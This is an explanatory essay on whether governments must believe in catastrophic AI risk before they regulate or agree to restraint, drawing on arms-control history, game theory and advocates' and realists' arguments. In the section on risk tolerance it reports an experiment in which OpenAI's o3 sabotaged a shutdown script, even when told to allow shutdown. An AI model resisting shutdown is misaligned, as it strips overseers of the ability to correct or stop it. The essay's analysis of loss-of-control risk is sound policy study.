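# Must governments be persuaded of catastrophic risk before they regulate, or will they race regardless?

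## What the question asks

A government that could build a dangerous technology has to decide whether to pursue it while guessing what its rivals will do. People who study arms control and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far that decision depends on what leaders believe. Some think states will compete to build a powerful technology, and no rule against it will hold, unless they see it as a threat to everyone. Others think states compete even when they all fear the technology, or hold back for reasons that have little to do with fear. The dispute is older than AI, because governments faced a similar choice over atomic weapons, biological weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

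The current case is advanced AI. Several companies openly say they are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Their critics most fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop it. Many of these critics consider this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers any risk of harm on a very large scale, such as an engineered pandemic. Restraint is a state's decision to forgo, limit or delay a technology it could pursue. A moratorium is a complete halt, for a time or until stated conditions are met, which a state may declare alone or agree with others.

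### The argument in premises

The case for persuading governments first runs like this:

1. States compete for security, and no authority above them can enforce their promises to one another.
2. The technology promises an advantage to the state that obtains it first.
3. A state will give up that advantage only to avoid a danger that it believes to be larger than the advantage, and that it believes all states share.
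4. So states that do not recognise such a danger will race to build the technology.
5. States in a race reject rules that would slow them, or evade the rules they have accepted.
6. So governments must recognise the danger before regulation can bind them.

Scholars of international relations commonly hold that states compete because no authority stands above them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that where no institution can make and enforce international law, a policy that benefits a state if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. Today's leaders also cannot bind their successors, so even a rival with no hostile plans is a worry.

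The winner's advantage, meaning how much better off the first state to obtain the technology would be than the second, is more contentious. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the case for racing to superintelligence assumes a decisive military advantage, which would have to be large enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, objected in *Time* in 2023 that the winner of such a race may be the AI itself. The argument that governments will race can survive that objection, because it depends on whether they believe in the advantage, not on whether it is real.

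The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is more demanding than it looks. A government can accept that a technology might end humanity and still build it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 percent. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards a dominant China as no better than a loss of control. It will build, because a 10 percent risk is lower than a 20 percent risk. To change that decision, someone would have to raise the American estimate of losing control above 20 percent or lower the estimate of China going ahead below 10 percent. This is why the premise refers to a danger larger than the advantage. Macrosecuritization is the scholarly term for the process by which people come to accept a danger as a threat to all humanity that justifies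 extraordinary measures.

Plenty of recent testimony supports the claim that racing states refuse rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief among many policymakers since 2022 that removing safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. The London research institute Chatham House reports that opponents of a slowdown or a moratorium frequently appeal to competition between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts the Trump administration among those who oppose regulation for fear of losing ground. This is good evidence that rivalry gives governments a reason to refuse rules. It is much weaker evidence that fear of catastrophe would remove that reason, since these officials had shown little sign of that fear. The claim also covers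 only rules that would slow a state down, so it does not apply to rules that barely delay developers.

### Three meanings of "must"

The word "must" in the conclusion can bear three meanings, which stand or fall on different evidence.

The claim that governments must be persuaded first can mean that no government will accept a binding limit until it recognises the danger. One clear case of states giving up a valuable technology without that recognition would refute this. The claim can also mean that recognition makes restraint much more probable. A single case cannot settle that, so testing it requires comparing cases to see whether fear, or something that accompanied it, made the difference.

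The remaining possibility is the claim that persuading governments is the best use of advocates' next hour or dollar, which is about advocates' priorities more than about states. The head of the think tank CeSIA defends this claim outright in a July 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The post estimates that AI governance in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and that the right ratio would be nearer one to one, or even three advocates to each researcher. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy itself, and the post tells readers to discount its argument accordingly.

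The claim that persuasion is necessary is separate from the claim that it should be the priority. Persuasion might be necessary but still a poor use of advocates' effort, if governments will become alarmed on their own and will then mainly lack a reliable way to check a treaty. (The CeSIA post considers this and replies that political will probably won't rise fast enough unaided.) Persuasion could also be the best thing for advocates to do even if some governments would have regulated anyway.

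### Rules at home and agreements between rivals

"Regulation" can mean that a government makes rules for companies on its own territory, or that rival governments agree to hold back together. At home, a government can enforce its rules with courts, inspectors and fines. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom on safety, but that this is difficult outside a sovereign state. A legislature could require companies to report accidents, or to test whether their models help hackers, without holding any view about extinction or waiting for a rival to do the same.

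An agreement between rivals also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's idea of a transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose a state to attack or espionage. A government might therefore be convinced of the danger and still refuse to admit inspectors.

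So persuasion may have to come first for treaties but not for domestic law. The two cases overlap, though, because a domestic law strict enough to slow the leading companies will meet the same objection about rivals as a treaty. Belief in the danger may also matter after a law has passed. The CeSIA post says the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has had barely any strong enforcement, and warns that the EU's AI Act could be enforced just as weakly if officials do not think the danger is real.

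### Whom to persuade, and of what

Leaders can order a halt or sign a treaty, legislators write the statutes, officials draft and enforce them, and publics can punish inaction at elections. The CeSIA post identifies the main target as roughly 100 people worldwide who set direction and the 1,000 or so staffers, cabinet advisers, think-tank staff and leading journalists around them. It sorts policymakers into four levels, from those who know that serious people see a big problem, to those who are convinced of it themselves, to those who push for safety, to those who push for it even if they must make sacrifices or act alone. By its count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, and perhaps three had reached the highest level.

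The public seems more persuaded than governments, at least in polls. A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. But the CeSIA post notes that few people name AI when pollsters ask which issues matter most to them, so those who agree with an alarming statement in a survey won't necessarily vote on it.

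Officials may also be wrong about who is handling the problem. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report that the policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say regulation will fix things.

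As for what these people would have to believe, four beliefs do different work in the argument:

- Harm is likely. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, in which case its severity hardly matters.
- Harm would be severe. This has to be weighed against the cost of losing the race, which can sound just as grave. Chatham House calls losing an "existential risk", but that is a risk to one state, and it is a reason to hurry.
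- Harm would hit the builder too. A weapon that devastates only the enemy is an attractive weapon. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post, argues that if people in power realised that AI threatened them personally, they would treat it as seriously as a possible war.
- The rival believes all this as well. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the estimate of what China would do counts for as much as the estimate of the danger.

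Most public argument about AI risk is about how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be. The other two beliefs matter at least as much for an agreement between states, and game theory helps show why.

### The security dilemma and two games

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants war. Jervis contrasts the dilemma with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy able to do that could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies.

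Whether states can escape depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. In the tables below, two states each choose to hold back or to race. The first number in each box is what state A gets and the second is what state B gets. The numbers are illustrative, but their order follows Jervis.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race:

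| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Now change one payoff. Let the state that races alone get 2 instead of 4:

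| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Stag hunt, the older name, comes from a story of Rousseau's. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back and one where both race, because neither side gains by switching alone.

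The payoff that changed is the value of winning the race alone. A state that expects the harm to ruin whoever builds the technology would value that win less, and so has less reason to race.

In the assurance game, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to that. A expects 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing, so it holds back only if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from racing, which is more than the 3*p* from holding back at every value of *p*. A therefore does better by racing however much it trusts B, at least if the states play only once. Jervis adds that indefinite repetition can make cooperation rational even in a prisoner's dilemma.

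Two sides that both prefer mutual restraint may still race. Jervis thought the security dilemma was driven more than anything else by the fear of holding back while the other side does not. The assurance game supports his view. If holding back alone scores −3 instead of 0, A needs to be more than 80 percent sure that B will hold back. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was mainly about this payoff. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. Inspection helps in an assurance game because it raises *p*, A's confidence that B will hold back. Breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones also helps, since each side then risks little at every step.

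Fear of a catastrophe would rarely change only one payoff. If a race by both sides becomes worse than falling behind, a prisoner's dilemma turns into what Jervis and others call Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down. If a rival's reckless project could kill everyone, holding back alone offers no safety either. Formal models of an AI race allow for this. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) gets either of the games above, or one in which restraint is best whatever the rival does, depending on the size of the risk and on whether two projects are more dangerous than one. States are also not two players choosing once. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argued that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, though they are still useful for finding out which payoff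 people are arguing about.

Governments deciding whether to compete sometimes overlook the possibility that neither side will. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain alone built, if Russia alone built and if both did, and recommended building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. A race narrative, the public claim that states are already competing to build a technology first and that one of them must win, also leaves out the possibility that no state builds it.

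### Where the four views part

The persuasion-first view is that governments may prefer mutual restraint to winning alone once they recognize a shared danger, and that little else will change their preference. The rivalry view is that winning still brings an advantage even when governments fear catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that governments alert enough to take the danger seriously would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake. A third view is that restraint depends less on what states believe about catastrophe than on whether they can check on each other and how much military use the technology has. The last view is that regulation can begin with ordinary concerns such as fraud, hacking or the safety of children.

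The disagreement is over three questions. Can fear of catastrophe outweigh the advantage of winning the race? Do rivals who share that fear still need inspection before they can trust each other? Could rules that governments adopt for smaller reasons ever become strict enough to stop a race?

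## The view that governments must be persuaded first

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, developed the fullest theory behind this view in his 2022 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto. He argued that states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy humanity because leaders can describe such dangers in two competing ways. They can say that a technology threatens the nation, because a rival could get it first, or that it threatens humanity, whoever gets it. People who accept the first description will look to military strength, deterrence and the balance of power, while those who accept the second have a reason to limit their own country as well as its rivals.

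No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so Sears thought that the great powers settle the matter among themselves. If they agree that a danger threatens everyone and matters more than their quarrels, extraordinary measures become possible. If they don't, each puts its own security first. He called the bad outcome "macrosecuritization failure": somebody with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity and proposes a way out, and states do too little to remove the danger. In his account, three conditions decide which description prevails:

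- How stable the distribution of power is. A state that expects a rival to overtake it has more reason to worry about what the rival would do with a new weapon.
- Which domestic groups have influence, and what they want. Scientists, generals and officials compete to define the threat for the government.
- What leaders themselves believe about the threats they face.

Sears studied three cases in detail: the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2023) describes the wider puzzle. The great powers came to agree that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter threatened everyone and called for extraordinary action, but they never agreed on climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons or the loss of biodiversity.

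Leaders' beliefs are only one of the three conditions. Advocates can try to change those beliefs and join the domestic contest, but they can do little about the distribution of power. If the United States and China each fear that the other will overtake them, Sears's theory predicts that warnings on humanity's behalf are unlikely to succeed, however good they are. Someone who thinks rivalry usually outweighs such warnings could accept most of this.

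### Where the idea came from

Sears took the concept of macrosecuritization from Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver of the Copenhagen School of security studies. In the school's theory of securitization, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, and the audience whose consent matters accepts this. Measures that would normally be unacceptable then become legitimate. Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, gives the example of a coal power station near a border, whose smoke kills ten people a year on the other side. Nobody expects the neighbouring country to bomb it, but if a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

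Securitisation theory had mostly dealt with states and similar groups, which easily come to see one another as threats. It is harder to find audiences who accept that something threatens the whole world. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) examined the levels between these two. Macrosecuritisation covers any appeal on behalf of something larger than a state, such as the West, socialism, Islam or humanity.

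During the Cold War each bloc thought it was defending its way of life, and that larger conflict made many regional rivalries secondary. Futerman hopes that a threat from AI could do the same to the rivalry between the United States and China. The Cold War is an awkward model, though, because defending its way of life gave each side a reason to build more weapons.

In 2024 Futerman used Sears's theory to criticize Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* argued that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must win. Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". Of its 7 uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity, while three described a race with China.

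Futerman objected that such an essay helps create the race it describes. Once officials think supremacy in AI is essential to national survival, they will race even if nobody is racing against them. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the German bomb project had failed. Aschenbrenner hoped that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety. Futerman replied that Washington would have to treat AI as a national emergency to get that lead, and would then have to abandon that attitude before it could spend the time on safety.

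Word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but not whether the essay influenced a government. The national description was also used beyond the essay. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 American statements from government agencies, technical and scientific bodies and the media, and found two dominant ways of treating AI as a security matter, one of which stresses concrete adversaries.

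### Officials who do not believe the companies

Sears's theory is about great powers that hear a warning and set it aside. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think most officials have not taken in the warning about AI at all. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out the institute's position that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. It says that rapid progress has caught governments and voters unprepared, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe.

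In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite an AI policy adviser's impression, from June 2025, that Congress generally did not believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence, though there were important exceptions. TIME reported in 2024 that policymakers in Washington mostly took talk of human-level AI for marketing hype or a vague metaphor. The two accounts agree, though neither is a survey. Yudkowsky and Soares add that politicians who want to win "the race" may only have better chatbots in mind.

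In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that some of their acquaintances have tried to interest officials in smaller dangers first, such as terrorists getting help from a chatbot, and that years of this have produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. They accept that the problems overlap a little, but a rule against deepfakes, or even one against AI-assisted bioterrorism, does not stop a company from building a machine smarter than its makers. They think the world is extremely unlikely to respond adequately without facing the real problem, and they doubt there is time to work up to it through a series of increasingly alarming topics.

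They also think the indirect approach is unnecessary. Soares recalls a dinner at which people worried about AI brought up terrorism. A sitting elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI, which somebody could build within three years and which might wipe out humanity.

*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* calls for a globally coordinated halt and warns governments against any plan that needs the companies' consent. It argues that if OpenAI closed, another company or another country would carry on. The scale of this remedy helps explain why governments would need to be so convinced of the danger. A government that merely suspects a problem might order some safety tests, but it is much less likely to shut down the leading projects at home and press its rivals to do the same.

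Google's chief executive is more hopeful, in a remark that Yudkowsky and Soares quote with some exasperation. He thinks the underlying risk is quite high, but that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. If he is right, governments will become alarmed without much help from advocates. Miotti (2026) disagrees in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

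### Stopping out of self-interest

The physicist Max Tegmark makes the bolder claim that a government that understood the danger would stop even if it did not trust its rival. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) responds to the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies would advance quickly in AI, gain military superiority, and then share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Tegmark objects that this strategy assumes somebody can win. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in what he calls a suicide race, both sides lose massively if either finishes. He thinks the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, is a suicide race because developers will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

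When a reader asked what would happen if China refused to cooperate, Tegmark replied that he did not expect either country to need an agreement. He argued that an American government gains nothing by letting an American company build something that would remove it from power, and that the Chinese Communist Party is in the same position with Chinese companies. Each would therefore stop its own developers, and the two would then share an interest in stopping everyone else. Tegmark thinks none of this has happened because leaders have not yet understood these incentives, and he blames an industry campaign that he compares with those for tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol.

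Tegmark's account is the purest form of the persuasion-first view, since it leaves almost nothing for treaties or inspectors to do at the start. It also goes further than the assurance game, because it treats holding back as the better choice whatever the other side does.

Tegmark is also more favorable to ordinary regulation than Yudkowsky and Soares are. Countries already set safety standards for medicines and aircraft without asking their rivals, and he wants them to do the same for AI. Companies could sell "tool AI", his name for AI that people can control and use for specific goals, once it met the standards. To sell AGI, they would have to prove a numerical limit on the risk, as the makers of jet engines do, and at present they cannot. But weaker rules would allow AGI, so legislators would have to insist on that proof, knowing that it would stop the companies' most ambitious projects.

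Tegmark's readers raised good objections. One was that, much as in Katzke and Futerman's example, a United States that is confident China will go ahead might do better to race, even if it thinks an AI takeover is very likely. Another reader noted that a government could impose strict standards on consumer products while it built AGI in secret for military use. That reader thought the argument could work only if each side can trust the other to apply its standards to everything, or if everyone already knows that AGI would very probably be uncontrollable. The first condition requires the international cooperation that Tegmark wanted to do without, and the second is the point in dispute.

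The strongest objection to persuasion as a strategy is that it can backfire with officials who think they could study a dangerous system safely in a laboratory. They would want one so they could learn what their enemies might soon have. The more dangerous they are persuaded it is, the more they will spend to get one, unless they also come to believe that it would escape.

So Tegmark's conclusion follows for leaders who are nearly certain that whoever builds AGI will lose control of it. The argument weakens as they become less certain, because what the rival will do starts to matter again.

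### Persuading legislators

Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, a campaign group that tries to create this kind of belief by meeting with lawmakers. His *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) ranks three possible results of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. He calls the result insufficient if governments endorse voluntary measures that ignore extinction, adequate if they acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit further development, and excellent if they add concrete limits. He would prefer to ban training any system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly the size of ChatGPT, outside a single international project.

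Miotti objects that under the companies' voluntary scaling policies, auditors have to show that a system is dangerous, when he thinks the company should have to show that it is safe. He also objects that a company may set its policy aside if it decides that a competitor is behaving more dangerously, so the rules give way to competition when they are most needed. That is a strong argument against letting companies write their own rules, but it doesn't apply to binding domestic law.

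ControlAI's method follows from the ranking. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says the aim is to build common knowledge through frank briefings on the risk of extinction. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Some obstacles had little to do with AI. One parliamentarian told her that if a company were building something with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for". That parliamentarian might have accepted everything she said about the technology and still seen no need for a law.

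The campaign has spread to other countries. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff on the need for a global prohibition, and Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports that over 40 Canadian parliamentarians publicly support the campaign. But common knowledge among legislators in London or Ottawa does not create common knowledge among rival powers, since a Chinese leader learns little about American intentions from a British MP's signature.

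### Necessary, or only helpful?

None of these writers quite shows that governments cannot restrain themselves without recognising a threat to humanity. Sears's cases can't show it because he looked only at dangers that somebody had presented as a threat to humanity, and asked why states sometimes responded and sometimes did not. If two states gave up a weapon because it was expensive or useless, and nobody had spoken of humanity, the case could refute the claim but would not be on his list. Belfield suggests that Sears might have included the international control of anti-ballistic missiles as an example of agreement between great powers. That case would support Sears if the superpowers signed because they feared for humanity. If they signed for narrower reasons, it would weaken the claim that governments must recognise such a threat before they restrain themselves.

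Futerman, who relies on Sears more than anyone else here, did not claim that governments must be persuaded first. He thought a moratorium on AGI might not need a strong appeal to humanity. If AGI were so expensive that only a huge government project could build it, states would only have to refrain from launching one. Nuclear powers might also hold back to preserve deterrence, even if fear of runaway AI were not widespread. The argument about cost looks weaker now that companies are openly pursuing superintelligence without waiting for such a project, but the argument about deterrence still stands. He also thought that technical standards, safety tests and various legal obligations could come about through normal politics, and that the real danger was officials who saw AI as a contest for national survival.

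Yudkowsky and Soares have a better case that governments must be persuaded first, but only for a worldwide halt to something that companies and governments badly want. It is hard to think why governments would agree to such a halt unless they believed the thing was extremely dangerous. The evidence is thin for smaller measures. Campaigns about bioterrorism have not stopped superintelligence so far, but that doesn't show that they could never lead to stricter rules.

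States can also recognise a danger and carry on as before. They have explicitly recognised the risk of nuclear war, for example, but have not reorganised their relations in response. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear routines give states a settled sense of their place in the world, which makes them unwilling to disarm. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policymakers tend to "eternalize" such threats, or treat them as permanent. These findings are compatible with the claim that belief is necessary, but they mean that convincing governments of a danger may lead to very little action.

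### Telling belief apart from restraint

The persuasion-first view can easily become true by definition. In an online discussion under the title *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one commenter argued that the government could not really know, because if it did it would be nationalising or banning the technology. By that reasoning, racing would always prove that a government did not believe in the danger.

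Sears's own vocabulary carries the same risk. He defines failure as a response too weak to reduce or neutralise the danger, so the claim that states hold back when macrosecuritization succeeds is close to circular. Historians can avoid this problem by examining his three conditions separately from the outcome. Minutes, diaries and private letters may show what leaders feared before they decided. If leaders privately feared for humanity and still built the weapon, that would count against the theory however failure is defined.

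For AI, those archives are mostly closed, and public statements are a poor substitute. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for the race to superintelligence to be reined in. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, welcomed the calls but said the situation required practical solutions. García Martínez took a more careful approach to judging belief. She found parliamentarians too polite to tell her that a briefing had wasted their time, so she discounted compliments and watched for actions, such as introducing a colleague or signing a public statement. One in three of those she met supported the campaign's statement, which acknowledged the concern that AI could cause extinction. Her method measures belief without waiting for restraint, but a signature is still weak evidence, since a backbencher who signs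 gives up nothing that the country could have used to compete. More than 70 British MPs and peers have since asked for a ban on superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, and the government has declined.

### Who speaks for humanity

Other critics worry about what would happen if persuasion worked. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed that security policy should protect humankind as well as nations. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a reply titled *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, doubt that the language of security can so easily be extended from nations to humankind. That language developed around the nation state, its emergencies and its enemies, and they expect it to keep framing problems in those terms. Somebody would also have to decide what humanity is and what its safety requires.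 They fear that a global security elite would do so within the existing hierarchy of states, and that the interests of the strongest would be treated as the interests of all.

They also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat is close and direct, so an emergency measure against it can end when the threat does. A risk may be distant and uncertain, and guarding against possible harm has no obvious stopping point. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

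Sears died in March 2023, before the criticism appeared, but his work suggests a reply. His framework relies on mutual restraint and resilience, and mutual restraint binds the great powers themselves. Describing a danger as a threat to the nation also justifies emergency powers, so rejecting the appeal to humanity would not keep politics normal. Sears had also recognized the problem by 2020, when he asked in a message quoted by Belfield "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?", admitted that his own work obscured differences, and called for a truly global discussion.

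That reply works better for the theory than for some of AI critics' plans. Tegmark expects the United States and China, once each has protected itself, to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world". Miotti's international project would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and would be responsible for stopping all others. Governments outside these arrangements could fully accept that superintelligence threatens everyone and still refuse to sign.

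## The view that rivalry wins whatever governments believe

Realists, who see international politics as a struggle for security, would expect the great powers to refuse as well. However much a government fears a technology, it still has to consider what a rival would do with it, and it has no higher authority to appeal to if the rival becomes a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, starts from this position. It argues that states compete to protect themselves, and that a voluntary pause by companies would not change this.

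The political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism is bleaker. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder summarises it as saying that states are stuck in an unlimited power struggle and constantly seek more power to make themselves safer. Snyder called the theory a major theoretical advance but had reservations about its pessimism.

Tinnirello applies the theory to AI in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. He accepts that a superintelligence might decide it had no use for people, and he thinks states will very probably use AI in war. He also discusses Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", under which anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity. On realist assumptions, nobody can make a state follow this principle. The prize is also unusually large. Rendall and colleagues, citing Tinnirello, say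 that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy. A state that holds back may therefore let a rival take the top place.

A government also cannot easily tell whether its rival shares its fear. A country that only wanted its competitor to slow down would express the same alarm and propose the same treaty as a country that was terrified. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, interpret China's diplomacy as an attempt to slow its competitor down. China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. That November, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Spying is weak evidence of bad faith, because governments also spy on countries with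 which they mean to keep agreements, but a worried American official may have little better evidence.

### Why a treaty would not hold

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would probably fail even if both sides were sincere. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a country only a few months behind might never catch up, and that both sides would know it. He illustrates the danger with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

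Such a prize would make cheating very tempting. Aschenbrenner contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each. If one side had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained little. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a country that secretly rushed to build them could threaten everyone else. He thinks an agreement to hold back on AI would be about as fragile as an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons.

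He wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of about two years and to use part of it for safety. They might, for example, delay for six months at a critical point. If their lead were only two months, he expects that they would race on regardless. Once it was clear that America would win, it could offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of the technology if China agreed to safety rules and limits on its spread.

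This deal has the same weakness that Aschenbrenner finds in treaties, since China would have to rely on a promise that America could break at will. Rendall and colleagues point out that China might also start a war before America had won, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead to make AI safer. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

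Dodge and Hochberg oppose a deal at any stage. They say China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. In their view, American institutions would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on nuclear agreements as precedents.

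The German case does not quite support their view. By their own account, the other parties to the treaty knew about the violations but lacked the political will to respond. Someone who thinks governments must be persuaded first could reply that a shared fear of catastrophe would supply that will. Their point about China being behind can also be used against them, because a country that expects to lose a race has a sincere reason to want it called off.

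They want the United States to deny China and its partners advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent, rather than seek a treaty. They admit that the present controls are sometimes evaded. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Aschenbrenner says the only approach with a record of success is the one America took with nuclear weapons, offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on the spread of the bomb. They reply that under Atoms for Peace, the sharing programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, technology and trained staff sometimes ended up in weapons programmes.

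### How much risk a government might accept

Dodge and Hochberg are far from complacent about the technology. They describe an experiment in which o3, a model made by OpenAI, sabotaged a script that would have shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important, and nevertheless advise the United States to go as fast as possible. (A footnote says that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section containing this passage, and that the authors edited it.)

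Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They draw a parallel with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war.

An invented example shows how high that tolerance could go. Suppose a government scores victory at 100, defeat at 20 and ruin at 0. If it is sure to win by racing and sure to lose by holding back, racing has the higher expected score at any risk of ruin below 80 percent. If racing gives it an even chance of winning, the limit is about 67 percent. If the government thinks defeat is as bad as ruin, it will race at any risk short of certainty. All this assumes that the rival's AI would be safe. If it might not be, holding back is worth even less.

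Raising this government's estimate of the risk from 10 to 40 percent might therefore change nothing. Persuading its leaders that defeat would be survivable could do more. Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend the gamble, which they call "global Russian roulette" when several powers take it at once.

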